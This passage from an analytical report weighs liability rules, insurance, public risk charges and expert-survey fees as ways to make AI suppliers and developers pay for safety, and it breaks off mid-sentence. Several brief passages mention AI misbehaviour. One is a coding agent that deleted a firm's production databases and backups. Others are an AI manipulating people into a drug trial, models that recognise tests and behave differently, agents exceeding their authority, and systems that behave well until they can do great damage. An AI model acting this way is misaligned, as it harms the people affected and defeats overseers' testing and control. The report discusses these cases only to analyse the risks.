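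A prize paid when a system passes would give the winner little reason to keep it safe afterwards. The agencies could instead pay the prize in yearly instalments and stop if the system failed a later test. The total would have to be larger, because developers value later payments less. The NHS's separation of payment from volume would also help, because a supplier that charges for each automated decision earns more when the agency sends fewer cases to officials. A fixed fee would remove that reason to discourage human review.

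### How far AI resembles a medicine

An AI supplier can quickly change its model after testing, whereas a medicine's formula stays the same from trial to prescription. The contract could allow changes but suspend the safety payment until the new version passes a retest. This would be more practical than requiring the supplier to keep the tested version, which would deprive the agency of improvements and security fixes.

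Antibiotics are a closer comparison than most medicines because an unchanged drug can become less effective as bacteria change. An AI system can likewise become less accurate when benefit rules or claimants' documents change. The NHS's power to change a drug's payment band is a useful precedent, although an AI contract would need reviews far more often than every three years.

Companies usually test medicines on volunteers before selling them, and each volunteer provides separate evidence about side effects. Testing an AI system on past claims can provide similar evidence about routine errors, but not about a fault that stops every payment at once. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Under a purchase promise, a buyer could therefore pay for a reduction in routine errors shown by tests, but protection against severe incidents would still depend on entry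 conditions and on who pays after a failure.

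## Assigning liability and requiring insurance

In the hypothetical benefits purchase, the supplier of System B, the safer and more expensive system, would probably ask for a liability cap. If the contract set the cap at $12M, one year's fees, the supplier would pay 8% of the loss from a severe $150M incident. The agency and its claimants would bear the rest, unless claimants could sue the supplier themselves.

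Suppose a safeguard costing $0.5M a year would cut the chance of such an incident from 1% to 0.5%. It would lower society's expected loss by $0.75M a year, so it would be worth buying. But it would lower the supplier's expected payment by only $0.06M (0.5% of $12M), so the supplier wouldn't buy it.

Raising the liability cap helps only if the supplier has enough assets to pay a larger claim. A supplier with $30M of assets and no cap would gain $0.15M a year from the safeguard. The supplier would need to have at least $100M to lose before the safeguard paid for itself.

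Insurance can supply the missing money. If the agency requires $150M of cover, the insurer takes on an expected loss of $1.5M a year, which the safeguard would halve. If the insurer passed on the full reduction by cutting the annual premium by $0.75M, the supplier would buy the safeguard. The agency must also raise the liability cap to $150M, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes.

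| Arrangement for System B | Supplier's yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it cover the $0.5M cost? |
|---|---|---|
| $12M cap | $0.06M | No |
| No cap, but only $30M of assets | $0.15M | No |
| $50M cap and cover, safeguard fully priced | $0.25M | No |
| $150M cap and cover, premium based only on revenue | Nothing | No |
| $150M cap and cover, 25% discount for the safeguard | $0.375M | No |
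| $150M cap and cover, safeguard fully priced | $0.75M | Yes |

Full insurance cover at a premium based only on revenue is worse than the original cap, because the supplier no longer has even $12M of its own money at risk. The 25% discount is still too small, although it matches the most that cyber insurers usually give for good security.

Compulsory insurance would also change the bids. If each supplier added its expected severe loss to its price, A would cost $13.0M and B $13.5M, so B would win only if the agency still gave it credit for making fewer routine errors. The agency should leave the insured loss out of its bid scoring, since the price would already include it.

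### Who pays, and on what condition

A failure in the claims system could start in the supplier's software, in another firm's underlying model or in how the agency uses them. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect liability in the United States to fall mainly on developers and providers when a system is not good enough for its task or pursues goals its user did not set. A user who deliberately misuses a system is liable. But victims are unlikely to recover enough money from a terrorist group in court, which raises the question of whether the developer should be liable too.

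The law can make several firms jointly liable, so a victim can collect the whole loss from any of them. If System B's supplier can pay only $30M, the model's developer would have to pay the other $120M. Joint liability protects victims, but each firm may need insurance against the same loss, and their insurers have a reason to spend money blaming each other. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm most effectively when the law puts all liability on one party, removes the need to prove fault, or does both. However, putting all liability on one party gives the others less reason to be careful.

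Under a fault rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care, whereas strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that fault rules suit AI badly because courts usually ask whether a developer skipped an established precaution, and rarely whether it was reasonable to release the system at all. If System B's safeguard were new and no competitor used it, a claimant would struggle to prove that the supplier was careless to leave it out.

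However, a fault rule can give suppliers with less to lose a reason to buy the safeguard. Suppose courts would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care. A supplier that bought it would owe nothing after an incident, which would eliminate the entire 1% chance of having to pay. The safeguard would then be worthwhile for a supplier with more than $50M to lose, compared with $100M under strict liability. This advantage disappears if courts don't know which safeguards a careful supplier would use.

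Some firms will ask to insure themselves. Large companies often do this through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that Google and Microsoft already use pure captives, and expects major AI companies to do the same if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks. Such a company could adequately self-insure against a $150M incident, because it could pay the whole loss and would therefore want the safeguard. But a captive brings in no outside money or independent scrutiny, so it would be inadequate for a disaster whose losses exceed the company's assets. An agency could accept self-insurance from suppliers that prove each year that their assets far exceed the possible loss.

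### Liability law in Europe

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some harm that software causes. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

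An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctions. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person doesn't have to explain how the AI system works and only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage.

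Manufacturers stay responsible for updates and for changes through machine learning while the product is under their control. If a supplier builds a defective model into its product, the supplier and the model's developer are jointly liable. No contract or national law may cap what they owe an injured person.

The directive would still do little for someone whose benefit claim a system wrongly refused. It covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss. Discrimination and privacy breaches do not trigger liability by themselves either. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so some victims of a scheme like Robodebt might have a claim. Only individuals can claim, so the agency's own losses would remain subject to the $12M cap. System A would not count as defective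 merely because a better product exists.

Manufacturers also have a defence if they can prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. The defence should not cover a high rate of routine errors, which a few thousand test claims would reveal, but it might cover a rare fault that no known test could find. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a victim may win a case against a firm that cannot pay.

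National governments have been slow to adopt the directive. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had passed a law implementing it by June 2026. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting on similar rules until January 2027 and expects to publish its final report late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

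The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, mainly to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. The European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, explains that courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. A rebuttable presumption of causality would also have helped victims connect the harm to the AI system. Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission published a notice of withdrawal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A benefit claimant who loses only money must therefore rely on national law, without the directive's help in obtaining evidence and proving causality.

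### American law and damages for near misses

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mainly on state law. Weil and colleagues describe four routes to compensation. Negligence requires proof that the defendant was careless. Product liability is strict, meaning the victim need not prove carelessness, but the product must be defective. Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts might extend that rule to AI agents. Of these, Weil considers only negligence clearly available under current law.

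California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards but does little to increase liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law's penalties are capped at $1 million. That cap applies even if an incident kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

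Weil wants courts to classify the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. But strict liability couldn't deter developers from risking a disaster that would bankrupt them or stop the courts from working, so he proposes charging for the risk earlier. When a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part. Its developer would have to compensate the volunteers who suffered side effects and also pay for the larger risk that the manipulation revealed.

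The size of the award depends on how often near misses occur. Let *H* be the part of a catastrophe's cost that the developer could not pay, and *n* the number of near misses expected for each catastrophe. The award after each near miss should then be

*H* / *n*

If *H* is $100 billion and there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, each award is $100 million. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, each award is $10 billion, which few developers or insurers could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks if near misses were that rare. A system that behaved well until it could do great damage might produce no near misses.

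Most American states allow punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly serious misconduct, which would exclude many developers that followed standard practice. Many states also cap the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that awards far above nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. A near miss that did $1M of harm could therefore support about $9M in punitive damages, far less than $100M.

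The Supreme Court also held, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Courts may consider the harm the conduct could have done to the person suing, but most of the award Weil proposes would reflect the danger to everyone else. Some states forbid insurers from paying punitive damages, so insurers there would have no reason to check for this risk beforehand.

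The proposal is easier to apply to smaller risks. Suppose a fault in System B stops payments from one office and does $1M of harm, and one such fault in 100 would spread to every office and do $150M of harm. If the supplier could pay only $30M of that $150M, the punitive award for the smaller fault would be the unpaid $120M divided by 100, or $1.2M. That is close to the $1M in compensation and well within the constitutional guideline. The court would still have to estimate how often such faults spread, and the supplier would have a new reason to hide them.

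### How insurers can make firms more careful

Insurers can make a firm more careful by basing its premium on its own risk, monitoring it, and refusing cover until it meets a safety standard. They can also refuse to pay if the firm breaks the policy's terms, or require it to pay the first part of any loss. If System B's supplier had to pay the first $12M, it would stand to lose as much as under the original cap.

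Some insurers also pay for safety work that benefits a whole industry. American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which had created new fire risks. Trout illustrates the incentive with a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant. The homeowner gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from the lower risk to all the houses.

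Trout's 2025 article sets out when these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurance has the most room to help when firms take too little care, which may happen because they couldn't pay for the harm, expect a government rescue, underestimate rare disasters, or are racing competitors to market. System B's supplier takes too little care because it has only $12M at stake. A supplier that would have to pay the full $150M already wants the safeguard, so insurance could easily make it less careful.

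Insurers must also be able to judge a firm's risk and influence its behaviour. According to Trout, whether they can depends on the type of firm, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete. For example, an insurer that fears losing customers may ask fewer questions, and some insurers have charged too little in order to win business.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, and least with small losses and with defective products, where customers already punish bad suppliers. In the benefits purchase, the agency can measure routine errors and reduce the supplier's fee, so it has little need for insurance against them. Insurance is much better suited to a severe incident.

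For advanced AI, Trout recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. He would not allow the major developers to use pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. In a mutual, the developers would have a reason to monitor one another, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. But a mutual with only a few members spreads risk poorly, and one disaster could exhaust its funds.

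Trout cites American workplaces as evidence that clear liability can lead insurers to improve safety. In the 1910s, the law made employers responsible for workers' injuries. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed over those two decades, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement insurers caused.

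Trout and three co-authors on his 2026 plan for insuring AI agents work for a company that insures AI. He says that he finished the 2025 research before he joined and that the company did not pay for it.

### The dispute over cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a recent test of whether insurers can improve the safety of a fast-changing technology. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers priced cyber risk poorly and did little to reduce it. They started with little data because American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

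Insurers also relied on long questionnaires that missed important details of how companies had set up their defences. Many feared that closer checks would drive customers to competitors. Because insurers could not measure security well, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often paid the same premium as before, like the supplier in the table whose safeguard saves it nothing.

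Insurers learned less than they could have even from paying claims. The lawyers they provided after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise help customers avoid liability without making their systems safer.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, also says that this second proof became standard because of insurers' worries in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best.

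Trout also defends crude pricing based on revenue and industry. Cyber insurance is profitable overall, which suggests that these are reasonable guides to total risk. A premium that rises with a firm's size or use of AI makes expansion more expensive, so it can restrain a reckless industry even if it doesn't reward any firm for taking care. This argument is weak in the benefits purchase, because the agency must decide 1,000,000 claims whichever supplier it chooses. Profits also show only that premiums exceed claims and costs, and customers may still suffer as many attacks as before.

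Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger evidence about how insurers behaved in the past, while Trout's case depends on whether recent changes last and spread to AI. Insurers have some advantages with AI, because they can test a live system fairly cheaply and many AI failures are accidents, whereas cyberattackers keep adapting to new defences. But tests reveal routine errors much more readily than severe incidents, and the nuclear insurers who priced rare accidents well were studying a much more stable technology than AI.

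Both sides support laws that require companies to disclose more about safety. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with these laws, since two decades of cyber insurance did not produce the data insurers needed. Mandatory incident reports would also help an agency that never buys or requires insurance.

### What AI cover a supplier could buy in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have not priced this risk, and a customer may learn only after a loss whether the policy covers it.

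By 2025 some insurers were already excluding AI from certain policies covering executives' decisions and professional mistakes. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Some insurers have gone further, with WR Berkley proposing wording that would exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms.

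An insurer with an approved AI exclusion might not use it. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that it will advise clients to avoid those that exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Other insurers have begun to sell explicit AI cover. Munich Re offers up to $50M of cover for errors by AI models. Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses covers agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. It is available from 1 January 2027. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it (report republished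 by the Hindustan Times).

Insurers rarely publish what they charge for AI cover. Trout and colleagues call the new products expensive and often narrow. In a survey they cite, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated generative AI cover. A 10% increase is modest for a risk that may be large, and people often pay less than they say they will.

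A policy can also pay much less for an AI claim than its headline limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes $5 million in cyber cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The agent had valid access, so a typical cyber policy might not have paid. An AI claims agent that stopped benefit payments would probably have valid access too, so the resulting losses might not be covered either.

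Insurers worry most about many claims from one cause. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400M or $500M at one company, but not thousands of claims from a fault in a widely used model. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary policies exclude failures of the underlying model. With such a policy, System B's supplier could meet the agency's insurance requirement without being covered for the most likely cause of a severe incident.

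An agency that requires insurance should therefore check that the policy names AI agents, covers both failures of the underlying model and financial losses to the agency and claimants, and has no low limit for AI. With a single $50M policy, System B's supplier would still save only half the cost of the safeguard. Several insurers might each provide part of a $150M policy, but the largest limits on sale suggest that this would be hard to arrange.

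Riedenstein argues that losing insurance could push companies to adopt stronger safety standards. This is plausible for a company with large assets, which would have to pay for its own mistakes. A small supplier with few assets may continue without insurance, since its customers and the public would bear most of a large loss. Riedenstein also reports a warning that small European firms, which mostly use AI that others build, could suffer if insurance becomes too expensive.

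Insurance conditions can also discourage safety reporting. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could deny cover to executives in some cases where staff had reported a safety problem under a voluntary industry agreement. Executives would then have a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them.

### Limited liability for approved products

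The US SAFETY Act limits a company's liability for a terrorist attack if its security product passes an official review and the company carries insurance. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, because companies feared that lawsuits could ruin them if their security products failed in another attack. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review a product's safety and effectiveness. If the department designates the product, the company must carry a set amount of liability insurance, and its liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount. Victims also cannot recover punitive damages from the company.

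A higher level of approval, called certification, gives the company a legal defence that can defeat a claim completely. The company loses that defence if it committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving the department information about the product.

The SAFETY Act does not require more insurance than a company can reasonably buy without distorting the product's price. If a similar law for AI had the same rule, and suppliers could buy only $50M of cover, the liability cap would be about $50M. System B's supplier would then have too little reason to buy the safeguard, so officials would have to notice during their review that it was missing. SAFETY Act designations normally last at least five years, but officials would need to repeat the AI review whenever the supplier changed the model.

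The Act has rarely been tested in court. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor had SAFETY Act approval. MGM sued more than 1,000 victims to obtain a ruling, then settled in 2019 for up to $800M before any court decided the question. A law for AI would need to define more clearly which incidents it covers, or victims and suppliers could spend years arguing over whether the liability limit applied.

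The benefits agency already knows about the safeguard, so it can require it in the contract, pay the extra $0.5M a year and check that it works, without a new law or a better insurance market. Liability and insurance are more useful for precautions that only the supplier knows about, if the supplier or its insurer has enough money at stake.

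## Public charges for risks that private insurers will not carry

Suppose private insurers will sell System B's supplier only $50M of cover, although a severe incident in the benefits system would cost $150M. The government would probably pay the other $100M, because it could hardly leave claimants without money. It can charge the supplier in advance for covering that risk. The annual charge for $100M of cover would be $1.0M for System B, which has a 1% chance of an incident each year, and $2.0M for System A, which has a 2% chance.

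Such a charge could also give B's supplier a reason to buy the safeguard that costs $0.5M a year and halves the risk. The safeguard would save the supplier up to $0.25M in private premiums and $0.5M in public charges. But if the government charged every supplier the same $1.5M, the safeguard would save only the $0.25M, and the supplier would leave it out. The government therefore needs a risk-based premium, a charge that rises with the payer's measured risk. Most public schemes that cover disasters have set their charges in other ways.

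### What reactor owners pay

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), Congress wanted to ensure that victims of a nuclear accident could collect compensation, and to encourage private companies to build reactors despite their fear of enormous claims. The act therefore limits the industry's liability and requires reactor owners to have money ready up to that limit.

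The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes who currently pays for nuclear accidents. Reactor owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all owners share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this provides about $15 billion, though some accounts still give $13 billion. Owners may have to add another 5%, or about $0.75 billion in total. If that runs out too, Congress must consider whether to provide more relief, for which owners pay nothing in advance.

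The private insurance gives owners a direct reason to take care. Insurers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to its premium, and Trout reports that the insurers' engineering ratings correlate with the safety findings of the NRC and the industry's own inspectors. In the shared layer, by contrast, owners pay an equal share for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. After a $10 billion accident, they would owe $100 million for each reactor, regardless of which one failed or how safe the others were.

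Nuclear plant owners have a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute got two senior executives dismissed by taking those warnings to the utility's board and the NRC. Besides the shared charge, the threat of regulation and the fear of losing public trust also supported this self-policing.

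For its first decades, the scheme also included a government indemnity, a promise to pay claims above the private cover. Owners paid a yearly fee of $30 per megawatt of heat output for this indemnity, so the fee for a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat was $90,000. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that such a fee could influence only how large a reactor the owner built. The fee did not fall if the owner trained operators better or replaced a worn valve. Congress later replaced the indemnity for large reactors with the shared industry layer.

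The worst American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71M in claims and legal costs. They had $140M of cover, so the other reactor owners did not have to contribute. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest surplus. But a charge for rare disasters will usually run a surplus until a disaster happens, so the surplus is weak evidence that the charge was high enough.

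### Bank premiums that follow supervisors' ratings

Deposit insurance comes much closer to charging for risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers of a failed American bank, normally up to $250,000 each. Until 1993, banks paid the same rate per dollar of deposits however they invested the money. A bank close to failure could therefore attract insured deposits and gamble with them, keeping any gains and leaving the losses to the insurer. Savings institutions with a similar flat-rate insurer did this in the 1980s, and their failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

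The FDIC now sets each bank's premium based partly on financial data and partly on supervisors' ratings of its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market changes. Under rates that took effect in 2023, a large bank pays between 2.5 and 42 cents a year for each $100 of its assets minus equity. A bank with $10 billion on that measure would pay between $2.5 million and $42 million a year, depending partly on its ratings.

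There is some evidence that risk-sensitive premiums reduce the risk that banks shift to a public insurer. Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2003) compared 56 countries in the 1990s and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to let banks shift more risk to the insurer. The effect was weaker in countries with risk-sensitive premiums, limits on cover, or rules that made depositors bear part of the loss. Those countries may also have supervised their banks better in other ways, so the study can't establish how much of the difference was due to the premiums.

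US deposit insurance also shows how a risk-based premium can stop working. From 1996 to 2006, more than 90% of banks paid no premiums, because the insurance fund had reached its target and the law stopped the FDIC from charging well-rated banks. Most banks could therefore take slightly more risk without paying more. A government that charges AI developers would need to keep charging them in years with few losses, even when the fund looked full.

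Premiums based on supervisors' ratings will also be wrong when the supervisors misjudge the risk. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. The government then protected all the bank's deposits, including those above the $250,000 limit. Protecting uninsured deposits there and at another failed bank cost about $16 billion by the FDIC's first estimate, and the FDIC recovered the cost through a special charge on other banks. An agency rating AI developers would have much less evidence than bank supervisors, who can draw on banks' long histories and detailed published accounts.

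### Terrorism and vaccine injuries

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them about $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and many then refused to cover terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that shares insurers' losses from large attacks.

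The government charges nothing in advance for this cover. Under terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $500M of such premiums and $600M of losses would pay $200M, and the government $400M. The government then recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies across the country. A landlord would pay the same surcharge rate regardless of how much they had spent on security. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

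An American fund for vaccine injuries collects money in advance. Since 1988, manufacturers have paid an excise tax on each dose of routine childhood vaccines, and the fund compensates people injured by those vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. Congress at first set different rates to reflect the expected cost of injuries, charging $4.56 a dose for the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine and $0.29 for polio. In 1997, Congress replaced these rates with a flat $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is now $2.25.

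The flat rate is simple, and the fund has built up more than $4 billion. But a vaccine that prevents three diseases is charged three times as much as one that prevents a single disease, even if the three-disease vaccine is safer. The original rates followed risk more closely, but like the flat rate, they did not distinguish between careful and careless makers of the same vaccine.

| Charge | Who pays, and when | What sets the amount | Does it reward care? |
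|---|---|---|---|
| Private nuclear insurance | Owners of each site, every year | Amount of cover and insurers' inspections | Yes |
| Shared nuclear layer | Owners of all large reactors, after an accident | An equal share per reactor | Only by giving owners a reason to watch one another |
| Former nuclear indemnity fee | Reactor owners, every year | Heat output | No |
| Bank deposit insurance | Banks, every quarter | Supervisors' ratings and financial data | Yes, if the ratings are accurate |
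| Terrorism programme | Commercial policyholders, after an attack | Size of each policy's premium | No |
| Vaccine excise | Manufacturers, on each dose | Number of diseases prevented | No |

### A fee for each training run

Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks proposes a charge for AI disasters too large for any insurer to cover. The charge is meant to vary with risk, as bank premiums do. It is an alternative to Weil's plan for courts to award punitive damages after near misses. Trout objects that courts would be inconsistent in estimating how a near miss relates to a catastrophe, and that developers might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards.

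The scheme would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute, meaning the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would list possible disasters and estimate the cost of each. Every year it would survey experts on how likely each disaster was for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The expected loss would be the fee for a training run of that size, and fees would stay fixed until the next survey. In return, the government would promise to pay for the listed disasters.

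If the surveyed experts put the chance that a model will cause a $100 billion disaster at 0.1%, its developer would pay $100 million before training it. Developers would also have to take part in the survey, because they know things about their models that officials do not. They could report what this knowledge implies about the risk without revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses.

If the fee is based on compute, a developer that reduces its own risk saves less than the expected harm it removes. Suppose five developers train models of the same size, each with a 0.1% risk, and one of them halves its risk. The average risk falls from 0.1% to 0.09%, so all five fees fall from $100M to $90M. The careful developer has removed $50M of expected harm but saves only $10M. Trout finds a similar fault in the nuclear fee, which was based on a reactor's size. Trout also mentions individualized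 fees. If experts estimated each developer's risk separately, the careful developer could save the full $50M, but the survey would be longer and each estimate would matter much more to a particular company.

### Paying experts to answer honestly

Trout relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for scoring answers when the true answer is unknown. Ordinary forecasting contests would not work here because they reward whoever turns out to be right, and the disaster may never occur.

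Each expert chooses an answer and predicts what share of the experts will choose each one. Let *a*ₖ be the actual share that chooses answer *k*, and *g*ₖ the geometric mean of the predicted shares (multiply all *n* predictions together and take the *n*th root). An expert who chooses answer *k* and predicts a share *y*ⱼ for each answer *j* scores

ln(*a*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *a*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *a*ⱼ)

The first term is positive when the expert's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and the positive number α sets its weight.

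Suppose experts must say whether the risk of a disaster is "low" or "high". The geometric means of their predictions are 25% for "high" and 74% for "low" (geometric means need not add up to 100%). In fact 40% say "high" and 60% say "low". Choosing "high" therefore scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and choosing "low" scores ln(0.60/0.74), or −0.21. An expert who predicted 30% "high" and 70% "low" loses 0.02 when α is 1, for a total of about 0.45 for answering "high" or −0.23 for answering "low". At $10,000 a point, this expert would receive about $4,500 for "high" or owe about $2,300 for "low", so the agency would also need to pay a basic fee to persuade people to take part.

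The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more colleagues to agree than the group as a whole expects. That expert will therefore think "high" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common, and will expect the best score from answering honestly.

Prelec's proof requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Respondents with different evidence must expect different answers from the group. Each must care only about their expected score and expect the others to be honest. The assumption of shared starting beliefs is doubtful for AI, since experts who have read the same research still disagree about how dangerous advanced systems will be.

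Trout says the available studies support the theory but that it needs more testing. In one study, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from lists that included invented ones. The researchers could check the answers, and the participants did not stand to save millions of dollars by lying.

### Collusion, shared ignorance and extinction

An AI developer would have a strong motive to lie. Suppose a false answer of "low" reduces its $100M fee by 1%, or $1M. In the example above, the lie loses the developer 0.68 points, so the agency would have to pay about $1.5M a point to make honesty worthwhile. That is almost 150 times the $10,000 rate. Trout suggests either greatly increasing the payments or leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee.

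Leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee would make it harder for developers to agree to understate the risk, because each could break the agreement and raise its rivals' fees without raising its own. But this could also tempt a developer to exaggerate the risk, so the agency would still need truth-serum payments large enough to outweigh the benefit of harming a competitor.

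Trout would make independent experts the vast majority of respondents, fine collusion heavily and reward people who report it. Trout would also bar participants from running their own polls shortly before the survey, because they would then base their predictions on the poll rather than their own knowledge. Independence might be hard to maintain, since many people who understand the most advanced models work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to.

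Experts can all be honest and still be wrong. In the 1970s, a study for the US government estimated that a reactor core would suffer serious damage once in 20,000 years of operation, while nuclear insurers' premiums implied about once in 400 years. Trout reports that a later review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth. If each such accident cost $10 billion (an invented figure), the yearly charge per reactor would be $0.5 million under the government's estimate and $25 million under the insurers'. The truth serum would have paid experts for honestly reporting either belief, but insurers had a further reason to be right, because they would lose money if they charged too little.

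The survey would also miss any disaster that officials did not think to include, as insurers missed the possibility of an attack on the scale of September 2001. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests a partial remedy, which is to adapt an exercise from the terrorism programme to AI. In that exercise, insurers estimate their losses in a detailed scenario, such as a bomb in a shipping container destroying much of a port. Similar exercises for AI could improve the estimates of cost and draw attention to neglected dangers, but they would do little to show how likely a disaster is.

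After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive the compensation promised in return for the fee. Trout concedes that a government is as judgment-proof as any company in such a disaster, but says that the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which makes a firm pay for the expected harm it imposes on others. The fee could still deter developers because they pay it before training begins.

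The size of the fee would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. At the $10 million per life that Jones used, the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a fee of $3.4 billion per training run. A 0.1% chance would justify $3.4 trillion, which no developer could pay, so the fee would amount to a ban. If officials believed the risk was that high, they would do better to ban the training run openly.

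### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use some of the revenue to help developers pay for research that lowers the risk and therefore their fees. Each developer would like the others to fund this research, since all of them can use the results. Trout's answer is quadratic financing, a matching rule from a 2019 paper by Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl. If developer *i* contributes *c*ᵢ to a project, the project receives

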